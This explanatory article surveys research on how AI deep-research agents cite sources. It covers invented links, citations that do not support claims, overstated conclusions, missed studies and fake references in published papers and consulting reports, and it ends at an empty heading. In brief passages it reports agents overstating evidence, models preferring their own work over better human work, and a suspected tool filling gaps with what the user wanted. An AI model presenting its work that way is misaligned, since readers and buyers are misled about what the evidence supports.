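Together, the two agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. But Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent did better than the average simpler system, so the gap reflects a problem with Gemini's agent more than with agents in general. The researchers suggest that an agent combining many pages may blend their addresses into new, plausible ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited. They could not inspect either system to check.

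Of the two kinds of broken link, a dead one suggests that the system retrieved a real page from an outdated index, while an invented one suggests that the model wrote the address from memory. About two-thirds of the broken links from OpenAI's agent were dead. All the broken links from GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models with search were invented.

The researchers describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but the method can overcount or undercount them. It counts a real page as invented if the page disappeared before the archive saved it. It accepts a made-up address if the site responds with its homepage, and it also accepts pages that load without their main content.

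The researchers gave three models a link checker called urlhealth and let them correct their citations while answering 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final rates are uncertain, because another breakdown in the paper counts 2.4% of GPT-5.1's proposed links as invented or dead. The checker also could not classify 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, bot checks and timeouts. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had already flagged.

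The repair addresses only the first test. A model replacing a broken link can pick any working page on the topic, and the study did not check whether the new pages supported the claims. Some repaired citations may therefore have errors that are harder to notice than a broken link.

### Working links that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, applied all three tests to reports by 14 models on 130 research questions. Their paper appeared in May 2026. An automated judge compared each sentence with the page it cited, and failed the citation if the page contradicted the facts, omitted them or left them uncertain. These are the pass rates for five of the models:

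| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 commercial models passed the first test more than 94% of the time and the second more than 80%, but they passed the third only 39–77% of the time. A reader who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would have noticed few problems with any of the models.

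Cited sources supported the models' claims less often when the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate on the third test fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. Pass rates on the other two tests stayed above 92%. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload, though longer research may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

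The method probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so a model that cites once per paragraph may score lower than one that cites every sentence.

A claim can be true even if its citation fails the third test. Hirsch and colleagues traced two such citations in reports by Nvidia's AI-Q. One report cited an OECD survey for the statement that large public pension investors hold roughly 6–7% of their assets in infrastructure. The survey does not support the figure, which came from other documents the system had read. Another report cited real articles about the US Space Force for the statement that it planned to put tracking data into shared databases. That plan was an error introduced by the search tool's summary of the pages. The first case is misattribution and the second is fabrication, but in both, a reader who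 follows the link finds a relevant page that doesn't contain the claim.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were fabrications, and most of the rest were citation mistakes. For TrajectoryKit, an open-source system that runs on a small model, 95% of the errors were fabrications. TrajectoryKit's citations supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed one, compared with 28.5% for MS-Agent, yet the two systems' reports scored about the same for overall quality.

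On 50 questions, telling AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information slightly raised the share of sentences with adequate citations, from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving the orchestrator excerpts from the original pages instead of another model's notes worked about as well.

### Statements that none of the sources support

A check can also start from the statements in a report and look for support in any of its sources. *DeepTRACE*, a 2026 ICLR paper by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, applied this check to public AI search and research products. It used 303 questions, 168 on debated issues and 135 from experts in various fields. The results describe the products as of August 27, 2025.

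The study reports both the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports and the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose a report makes ten relevant statements and cites its only source once. If that source supports the cited statement but none of the others, all of the report's citations are accurate, but 90% of its statements are unsupported.

| Agent | Relevant statements without support | Accurate citations |
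|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

*DeepTRACE* reports citation accuracy of 40–80%. This is not comparable to the similar range of 39–77% in "Cited but Not Verified", because that paper also counts the uncited sentences before a citation.

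These numbers are more reliable as evidence that unsupported statements were common than as a ranking of the agents. The researchers excluded the cited pages they could not read, about 15% of the total, so a statement supported only by a paywalled article counts as unsupported. GPT-5 was the default judge and also the model behind the best-scoring agent. In a test of 100 judgments about support, the judge's ratings correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

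Some of the published figures are also odd. The text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, ten points lower than the figure in the table. For GPT-5's agent and two other configurations, the percentage of statements that are relevant and the percentage of relevant statements that are unsupported add up to exactly 100%, which would be a strange coincidence for two separate measures.

### What no citation check can find

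A check that starts from citations skips every sentence without one. In the ReportBench tests, OpenAI's agent averaged 38.9 uncited and 88.2 cited factual statements per report, and Gemini's agent averaged 49.6 uncited and 96.2 cited. Roughly a third of each agent's factual statements therefore had no citation to check.

Li and colleagues checked the uncited statements separately by having two Gemini models search the web and vote. The models judged 95.8% of the statements from OpenAI's agent and 92.2% of those from Gemini's to be correct. This check estimates whether a statement is true but doesn't trace where the agent got it, so a correct statement written from memory would pass.

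Citation checks also cannot reveal relevant documents that the agent never retrieved. The surveys behind ReportBench cite 153 works on average, and each agent's reports included less than 4% of them. This comparison is harsh because experts often cite several papers for the same point, and OpenAI's agent cited only about ten sources per report. ReportBench could measure these omissions only because it had the experts' reference lists.

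An answer can also be one-sided even when its citations are accurate. GPT-5's agent had the highest citation accuracy in DeepTRACE, yet 54.7% of its answers to debate questions presented only one side.

Each citation can support part of a conclusion even when the sources as a whole do not justify it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured this by searching all the documents a report cited for evidence that supported, limited or contradicted its main conclusions. On 65 research questions, an automated judge found that 29% of the conclusions by GPT Luna 5.6 materially overstated the evidence, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini's deep-research agent. These judgments are subjective, and a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags.

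Agents overstate claims partly because they often don't open the pages they cite. Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna worked mostly from search excerpts, typically about 585 characters long, which may leave out a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues had both models write their reports again with the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, or both.

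| Condition | Luna: overstated conclusions | Sonnet 5: overstated conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Both | 12% | 25% |

The instructions worked much better when the model had the full text. But this method examines only the documents in the report, so it cannot detect contrary evidence that the agent never found.

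Finally, a source can support a claim and still be wrong. A report that accurately summarizes a retracted paper passes all three tests, as does one that correctly quotes an outdated hallucination rate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the source's reliability.

### Checking five citations out of sixty

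Suppose a report has 60 citations, six of which don't support their claims, and a reader checks five at random. The chance that all five are sound is:

(54/60) × (53/59) × (52/58) × (51/57) × (50/56) ≈ 0.58

The reader therefore misses all six about 58% of the time. The next table shows how this chance changes with more checks and when only one citation is unsupported.

| Citations checked | Chance of finding none of six | Chance of missing the only one |
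|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 92% |
| 10 | 32% | 83% |
| 23 | 5% | 62% |

If the only unsupported citation is behind the report's main conclusion, a few random checks will probably miss it. A reader with time for five checks should start with the claims that matter most.

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognizes every unsupported citation. If the reader recognizes only 60% of them, the chance of finding none in five checks rises to 73%. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields and included some claims with known answers. Even the specialists judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, although they could look for evidence beyond the cited source and knew that some claims were hidden tests.

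### When software checks the claims

Software can check all 60 citations, but it makes mistakes too. Huang and colleagues tested automatic verifiers on 621 claims from 15 reports. Their figures imply that about 59% of the claims were supported, so a verifier that approved every claim would have been right about 59% of the time.

Four tools that judge claims from short search excerpts scored 52.5–58.5%. They often called a claim unsupported when their own search had failed, which made a retrieval gap in the verifier look like an error in the report. GPT Researcher, a deep-research agent used as a verifier, scored 69.1%. It approved nearly all the supported claims but also many unsupported ones, because it accepted pages on the same topic as evidence even when they didn't support the claim.

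The team's verifier searches for documents and then runs detailed queries on each one. It scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, at $1.16 per claim, and 87.2% with GPT-5. Reviewing the verifiers' verdicts and evidence over three rounds also raised the specialists' accuracy to 90.9%. An automatic verdict therefore seems most useful when it comes with the passage it is based on, so that a person can judge the dispute.

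Academic references without links need a different kind of checker. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents one that looks them up in the scholarly databases CrossRef, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested this checker and four others and found that they can give useful early warnings but sometimes misread references. The tools' databases also had missing works and incomplete records.

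These weaknesses can make real references look invented. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of 9,281 references in AI survey papers, most of the references left for manual checking were real. Nineteen were missing from the indexes the software searched, and the software had garbled another 18 while extracting them. Checkers can also miss invented details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 references in computing-education papers that combined a real title with at least some invented authors, which a checker that compares only titles would accept.

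A verifier that uses the agent's own index can repeat the agent's mistake. Suppose an agent cites last year's edition of a results table because the index lacks the new one. The verifier opens the stored copy, finds the number and approves the citation. If the index lacks the new edition 20% of the time, a verifier that searches the same index will miss it in all of those cases. If the verifier used a separate index with the same rate of gaps, and the gaps were unrelated, both would miss the new edition only 4% of the time. The real figure would probably be between 4% and 20%, because paywalls and blocked crawlers keep some documents out of both indexes.

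## Why the failure goes unnoticed in literature reviews

People read a literature review to avoid reading every study it covers, so they depend on the author or agent to report where evidence is lacking. They can rarely tell from the text itself, because supported and unsupported sentences sound alike, invented references look real, and nothing shows which studies the search missed.

### Why unsupported text looks normal

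In an example from Singha Roy and colleagues, a report confidently concluded that image generators that treat pictures as sequences of tokens look more promising than those built around Stable Diffusion, though the evidence was mixed. One of its sources found that people preferred a token-based model's images, but a table in the same source shows that model scoring lower than a Stable Diffusion model on another test. A reader of the report would see only the conclusion. All seven systems in the study made such errors, materially overstating at least 22% of their conclusions on each of four sets of questions.

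Invented references are just as hard to spot. In May 2026, Topaz and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* about invented references in biomedical papers. CIDRAP, a public-health news service, describes the letter's worst example in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were invented. Each fake fit the paper's narrow topic, named real urologists as authors and was dated 2023 or 2024.

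In a Chinese-language interview with 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz recalls using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking every reference, because chatbots are known to make them up. A journal editor still found one that did not exist, and Topaz began the project after that.

Xu and colleagues surveyed 30 peer reviewers. Of these, 76.7% said they don't thoroughly check references, and 80% had never suspected a submission of containing fake ones. Among 75 authors, 17.3% admitted they had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them.

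### Whether citations raise trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from GPT-4 and were at most three sentences long. Depending on their group, participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some groups saw links from a web search for the answer, while others saw random links from other people's questions.

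The average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five did. Random citations led to ratings about 0.27 points lower than relevant ones did, but still about 0.13 points higher than no citations.

That penalty for random citations is hard to explain, because participants rarely looked at where the links led. It may be a chance difference between the groups. The analysis treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

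A larger experiment found no such penalty. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) showed AI-generated search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The answers covered nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. References increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and invented or broken references had the same effect as valid ones.

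Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting that showed how confident the AI was in each part of its answer. The highlighting reduced trust whether it showed high or low confidence. A company that wants users to trust its product therefore has a reason to add references and leave weak claims unmarked.

### How often readers open the sources

Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if a participant moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. They gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, probably because people check when they already have doubts.

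Three other studies recorded clicks:

- *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked a panel of Google users. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results.
- Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references.
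- Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, analyzed logs from Asta, a research assistant that writes literature summaries with citations.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* | Visits to pages with an AI Overview in which the user clicked a cited source | 1% |
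| Haddad and colleagues | Literature summaries from which the user opened at least one paper's page | 3.8% for low-quality summaries, 5.5% for high-quality ones |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers on which the user pointed at a citation | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicks on references in ChatGPT, the highest rate of the nine systems | About 12% |

The students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even with systems that gave poor references. Asta's users opened papers least often from summaries that a language model had rated low quality, although checking those summaries would have been most useful.

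These rates somewhat understate how often people check, because Asta displays supporting excerpts inside the summary and Haddad and colleagues count clicks on those separately. Such clicks became 27% more common between a user's first and fourth query, so some people learn to check. None of the studies followed researchers preparing a review for publication, who have more reason to open their sources than someone who is just curious.

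### Invented references in published papers

Two audits from May 2026 show that many invented references get past authors, reviewers and editors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. The researchers searched for each title in two scholarly databases, then looked up the unmatched ones in Google Scholar.

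Some real references always fail this kind of check because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers therefore used the failure rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the increase above it. They estimated that papers in the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The data end in August, so the total assumes that the trend continued to December. Zhao and colleagues call the estimate conservative because their check tolerates spelling differences and looks only for titles that don't exist.

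By August 2025, invented references ranged from 0.21% of references on the biology site bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers. Most of the growth came from papers with a small share of invented references, so readers can't avoid them by skipping a few obviously bad papers.

Existing safeguards removed few invented references. About 78.8% of those in papers submitted to the preprint site arXiv passed its screening. When bioRxiv preprints with invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references were still there. Google Scholar also lists a growing number of works that exist only in other papers' reference lists, so a reader who looks up an invented reference may find an entry that seems to confirm it.

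Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*, a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the co-authors is based.

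Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Topaz suggests in the interview that people who write reviews often use AI to summarize large numbers of papers. Reviews also cite more works, as Topaz notes, so their share of invented references may be no higher. The difference still matters, because doctors and people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

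The two audits disagree on how common invented references are. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers, or about 0.013% of the references they could verify. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive, 0.27%, is about 20 times as high. One likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues' Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and invented references often have none. Practical Neurology adds that the team measured how many of the references it flagged were invented, but not how many invented ones it missed. The higher estimate is also uncertain because it attributes the whole increase in unmatched titles to AI without confirming each case.

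Neither study shows how many of these references came from research agents. Topaz and colleagues could not determine the cause, which they say might be careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, or businesses that sell fake papers. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers whose wording suggested AI use, and they speculate that AI search and research assistants contributed to the steep rise that began in mid-2024. Google and OpenAI launched their deep-research agents after that rise had begun, so those products can't have started it.

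### How a missing study changes the result

An audit can count invented references because they appear in the text. A missing study doesn't, even when it would have changed the conclusion.

Suppose ten studies of equal size have tested a treatment. Six found an effect of 0.5 and four found none, so the average effect is (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.30. If three of the studies that found no effect are missing from the agent's index, the average becomes (6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 7 = 0.43. The agent would also report that six of seven studies found an effect, when the true count is six of ten. Every citation in its report would still be correct and pass all three citation tests.

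The size of the error depends on which studies are missing. If the search misses three of the ten at random, these are the possible results:

| Missing studies | Chance | Average effect in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Three with an effect | 17% | 0.21 |
| Two with an effect, one without | 50% | 0.29 |
| One with an effect, two without | 30% | 0.36 |
| Three without an effect | 3% | 0.43 |

Random misses would therefore produce the 0.43 only about one time in 30. The risk is much higher when the missing studies have something in common. Often they all found no effect, because researchers are less likely to publish such studies. Human reviewers can run into the same bias, but they can search trial registers for unpublished studies and report that they did.

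*AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system that automates meta-analysis (the pooling of results from several studies), missed two of the seven studies in a meta-analysis by human researchers on how persuasive AI-written messages are. Its developers lowered the number missed to one after allowing for differences between the two searches.

### AI searches compared with systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study that meets stated criteria, so its list of studies can serve as a benchmark for an AI search. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) reports results from a continuing review conducted for a US government health agency. In 18 studies of 22 AI search tools, median recall was 17% when measured against searches designed by people. Recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool. The review covers research found by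 October 2025, so it includes many older systems.

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in July 2026. The researchers took questions from 20 recent reviews by Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments, and asked three chatbots to find the original studies. Each chatbot answered every question 12 times, four times for a user who claimed to be a patient, four for a clinician and four for a researcher.

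| Chatbot | Studies cited per answer | Share of cited studies that Cochrane included | Share of Cochrane's studies found | Overlap between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 15.8 | 64.6% | 63.1% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 52.3% | 37.0% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 69.0% | 17.3% | 0.56 |

The overlap is the number of Cochrane's studies that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. If each answer lists ten of these studies, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about seven.

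Gemini missed more than 80% of the relevant studies, but someone who judged the chatbots by their citations would probably have preferred it. Its citations included the highest share of studies that Cochrane's experts also chose, only 0.2% of its matched citations contained errors, and the researchers traced all its references to real publications. Claude found about twice as many of the relevant studies as Gemini, but it also produced all 23 of the references that the researchers couldn't trace.

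On average, a single answer included 39.2% of Cochrane's studies. All 720 answers together included 74.2%, so repeating a search can reveal studies that one run missed. But agreement between runs doesn't prove that a search is complete. ChatGPT's answers were the most consistent, and they still missed more than a third of the studies on average.

Smaller studies were also more likely to be missed. After accounting for publication date, citations and open access, Liu and colleagues reported that each doubling of a study's size raised its odds of being found by 50%. Larger studies usually count for more in a pooled result, so missing a small one affects that result less than missing a large one. But a review that includes only large trials may contain little evidence on patients or treatments that only small trials have covered.

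This test used ordinary chat modes with web search. Deep-research agents search for longer and may find more. The chatbots also answered broader questions than the Cochrane reviewers, who applied detailed criteria, so some of the other studies the chatbots cited may have been relevant.

*Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Kudelka, 2026) found similar instability in March 2026. The audit ran four widely available AI tools 16 times in total and compared up to 20 results per run with a librarian's list drawn from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Plain-language requests often returned too few papers, faulty records and little of what the librarian had found. Boolean queries, which combine keywords with words such as AND and OR, produced more records that Kudelka could trace. But repeated runs still returned different papers, even when individual records were correct.

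### What a review can report to expose gaps

A systematic review normally describes its search as well as its findings. According to Tay, in *Better AI Search Rubrics*, people who work on such reviews need to know what the authors searched, how they searched it and whether someone else could repeat the search. Suppose a review of how often chatbots hallucinate includes this description:

> We searched Scopus and PubMed on December 3, 2026, for papers with ("language model" OR chatbot) AND hallucination in the title or abstract. The search found 14 of the 20 papers we already knew were relevant.

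A reader can use these details to find gaps. The list of databases shows that the review probably missed many AI papers that exist only as preprints, as well as results that testing firms publish on their own websites. The query would miss a paper that uses "fabricated references" instead of "hallucination". The date shows that the review doesn't include any later correction or new edition of a benchmark.

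Finding 14 of the 20 known papers in the test set suggests a recall of 70%, but with so few papers, the true figure could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. The estimate will be too high if the test set favors famous papers, which are easier to find.

*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, illustrates this. It provides the date of its main searches (September 24, 2026), the exact queries and logs, and a list of what each additional source contributed. The scholarly database OpenAlex added 11 studies, following citations in Semantic Scholar added another 11, the conference site OpenReview added two, and a bibliography of language research added none. Without these extra searches, the review would have lacked 24 studies, and its readers would have had no way to notice.

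The main search found 145 of the 146 relevant papers the researchers already knew about. They warn that this is not an independent estimate of recall, because they had improved their search terms using known papers that earlier searches missed. They also rechecked 50 random records they had initially passed over and found none relevant, but that result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%, or 600 papers in a pool of 10,000.

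A deep-research agent could supply much of this information, since its log contains the queries and their dates. Repeating the search is harder because a web search engine doesn't publish a list of the pages it indexes, and the same query can return different pages a week later. The agent could also search named databases, but someone would still have to judge the queries. The Cambridge Medical Library advises against relying solely on an AI tool to write the search for a systematic review unless the user can identify errors in the search, explain what it does and adapt it to other databases.

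A test set can also show whether a search tends to miss a particular kind of study. In the ten-study example, a test set of well-known positive results would have given the search a perfect score. One that included two or three of the studies that found no effect could have revealed the problem before anyone calculated an average.

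## Why the failure goes unnoticed in technical due diligence

Technical due diligence checks a company's or product's technology before a purchase, investment or contract. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) lists it alongside financial, legal, operational and market checks. It covers how well the technology works, how unique it is and how soon it could become obsolete. The buyer mainly wants to know about problems, such as a security breach or a product that performs worse than advertised. A missing document can hide such a problem completely and make the report look favorable, whereas a missing study in a literature review can shift the result.

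### Why the decisive records are missing

Suppose an insurer wants to buy a customer-service chatbot, and the supplier claims on its website that the chatbot hallucinates in under 1% of answers. The best evidence for checking this claim would be the supplier's test results, its incident log and complaints from existing customers. These records are private, and the most important ones may be weeks old. Other useful records, such as court filings, may be in databases that require a login. An agent searching the public web will mostly find product pages, press releases and customer stories that the supplier wrote or approved, along with news articles based on them.

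The supplier also has a reason to keep bad results private, so a public search is probably least complete when there are bad results to find.

*A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (2026) describes a system that relies heavily on public sources. It starts with a stored profile of the company, including its founders and sector. Five agents then use Perplexity's deep-research service to study the company's market. One picks the sources it rates most reliable, and two others use them to research the sector and competitors. The last two look for "investment signals" and for recent developments such as partnerships and product launches, which companies usually announce, though they rarely announce failed tests.

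### How an empty search becomes a clean finding

Suppose the insurer's agent searches for cases in which the chatbot misled customers and finds none. The wording can change as the result passes through the system:

1. The searcher reports that three web searches returned nothing relevant.
2. The researcher notes, "No incidents identified."
3. The writer states, "The product has no history of misleading customers."
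4. The executive summary rates the risk as low.

The executive summary turns the searcher's report of three searches into a description of the product. No component invented an incident or a number, but the low rating is still unsupported. Citation checks offer little protection, because documents rarely state that something never happened. The agent may leave the sentence uncited or cite the supplier's own safety page, which does support it.

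How much an empty search should reassure the buyer depends on its recall, r, which here means the chance that it finds a problem if there is one. Let p be the probability of a problem before the search, and assume that the search never raises a false alarm. The probability that a problem remains after an empty search is:

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

If 200 of 1,000 suppliers have a problem, a search with 90% recall finds 180 of them and misses 20. The 800 sound suppliers and the 20 missed ones all get clean reports, so 20 of the 820 clean reports, or 2.4%, are wrong. With 30% recall, the search misses 140, and 140 of the 940 clean reports, or 14.9%, are wrong.

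The last column of the table covers a report that checks ten unrelated issues, each with a 20% chance of a problem, and finds nothing on any of them.

| Recall | Chance that a problem remains after one empty search | Chance of at least one problem after ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 22% |
| 60% | 9.1% | 61% |
| 30% | 14.9% | 80% |
| 0% | 20.0% | 89% |

The report reads the same in every row. If the only evidence is in the supplier's private log, a search of the public web has a recall of zero, so the chance of a problem stays at 20% however many searches the agent runs.

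### Tests on company research

*DRBench* is the most direct test of whether agents notice that company documents lack information the agents need. It hides facts in the emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides of fictional companies, and each of its 100 tasks also requires information from a public web page. An automated judge measures how many expected facts each report contains, whether the cited sources support its claims, and how good the report is overall.

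| Agent | Expected facts found | Claims supported by their citations | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research (GPT-5) | 42.0% | 83.6% | 93.0% |
| Gemini | 40.9% | 81.3% | 91.5% |
| Perplexity | 34.2% | 76.1% | 87.4% |
| Baseline agent with GPT-5 | 36.5% | 72.1% | 93.4% |
| Baseline agent with GPT-4o | 13.2% | 58.0% | 88.2% |

The three commercial products received the files directly, while the baseline agents in this table had to find them in the company's apps. Perplexity's agent found more than twice as many facts as the GPT-4o agent, yet its reports scored slightly lower for quality. A manager judging these reports by how well they read would have learned little about how much each agent missed.

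One study found that agents "consistently fail to identify when required information is missing" from the private files and should come from the web. One task asked how a grocery chain could benefit from FSMA 204, a US rule on tracing food. The company's files never mentioned the rule. Agents tried general queries such as "food safety best practices" instead of searching for the rule by name, and none of these queries retrieved it.

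Some agents also found a number but left out its context. According to a company file, 85% of transactions were linked to loyalty accounts as of the second quarter of 2024. The agent running on Llama 3.1 405B reported the 85% without the date, which a buyer would need to judge whether the figure was still current.

These results probably understate what the agents found, because the judge counted only a limited number of findings per report and gave no credit for useful facts outside its list. The models are also from 2024 and 2025.

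Investment research is closer to due diligence, although it usually concerns companies that publish their accounts. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared agents' reports with those of professionals from two firms. On the reports from one firm, professionals scored higher for comprehensiveness, coherence and depth of analysis, but not for their assumptions. They also predicted earnings per share more accurately than the agents did, but revenue less accurately. A language model again judged the quality of the reports.

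The research group Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to people. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in the October round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

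*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models in that round met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. That task is probably the closest of Epoch's to technical due diligence, and the result suggests that the best models can already do some of this work at a level people pay for.

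On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own due-diligence report may not help much. Epoch's scores measure the quality of a model's work, not how often it reports that it could not find a record.

### Invented citations in two consulting reports

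Consulting firms' review procedures should catch invented sources before a client sees them. In two recent cases, those procedures failed and outsiders found the errors. Neither report was a due-diligence report, and neither firm has confirmed using a deep-research agent, so the cases are evidence only about professional review.

Deloitte's 237-page report for the Australian government, published in July 2025, reviewed the computer system that applies automated penalties to welfare recipients. Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025) describes how Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed the problem because the report cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, that Rudge had never heard of and that seemed to be outside Crawford's field. Rudge then found up to 20 errors, including an invented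 quotation from a judge, and alerted the media.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which had commissioned the report, released emails that include a journalist's list of faulty references. The report cited a nonexistent book, attributed to Crawford, on five pages. It also gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and cited the article to justify a software design principle, although the article is about conditions on welfare payments.

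In a September letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said its team had used two AI tools just before delivering the report. The team gave the tools its source list and draft citations, and asked them to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. This could explain the invented titles, but not why the report used Carney's article to support a point about software.

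Deloitte's chief executive apologized in October 2025 and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

The department had also asked for a public statement of how Deloitte had checked the references. Deloitte replied that its chief risk officer had directed a comprehensive review and that the findings and recommendations had not changed, but it didn't describe how the reviewers had checked each source. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* shows that another update replaced the corrected version on February 3, 2026.

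KPMG's errors stayed online longer. Its October 2025 report described how companies around the world were using AI agents. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reported that only 5 of the KPMG report's 45 citations were accurate. Another 28 were altered versions of real sources, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero checked the 33 traceable sources against the claims they were cited for, and labeled 12 as supporting the claim, 7 as partly supporting it and 14 as not supporting it.

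One source in KPMG's report was a press release about the Austrian electricity company Verbund investing in a Swedish startup, Qurrent. The report described Verbund itself as using AI agents and added details not in the press release. In the source for the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" were people.

GPTZero sells the tool it used to check the citations, but for *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, the Financial Times verified the errors and contacted organizations named in the report. The bank UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways called those about it "not accurate". KPMG removed the report from its websites while it investigated.

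GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of companies using AI agents and copied its answers without checking them. If so, the tool may have filled gaps in the evidence with what the user wanted to find. But the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed which system KPMG used or how much of the report that system wrote.

In both cases, people could find the errors because the reports were public. Due-diligence reports are usually confidential, so a specialist like Rudge would probably never see one. Invented books and false claims about UBS also involve real people and organizations that can deny them. If a report wrongly states that a small supplier has had no security incidents, the supplier may be the only one that knows the claim is false, and it has little reason to correct it.

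### A report format that shows the gaps

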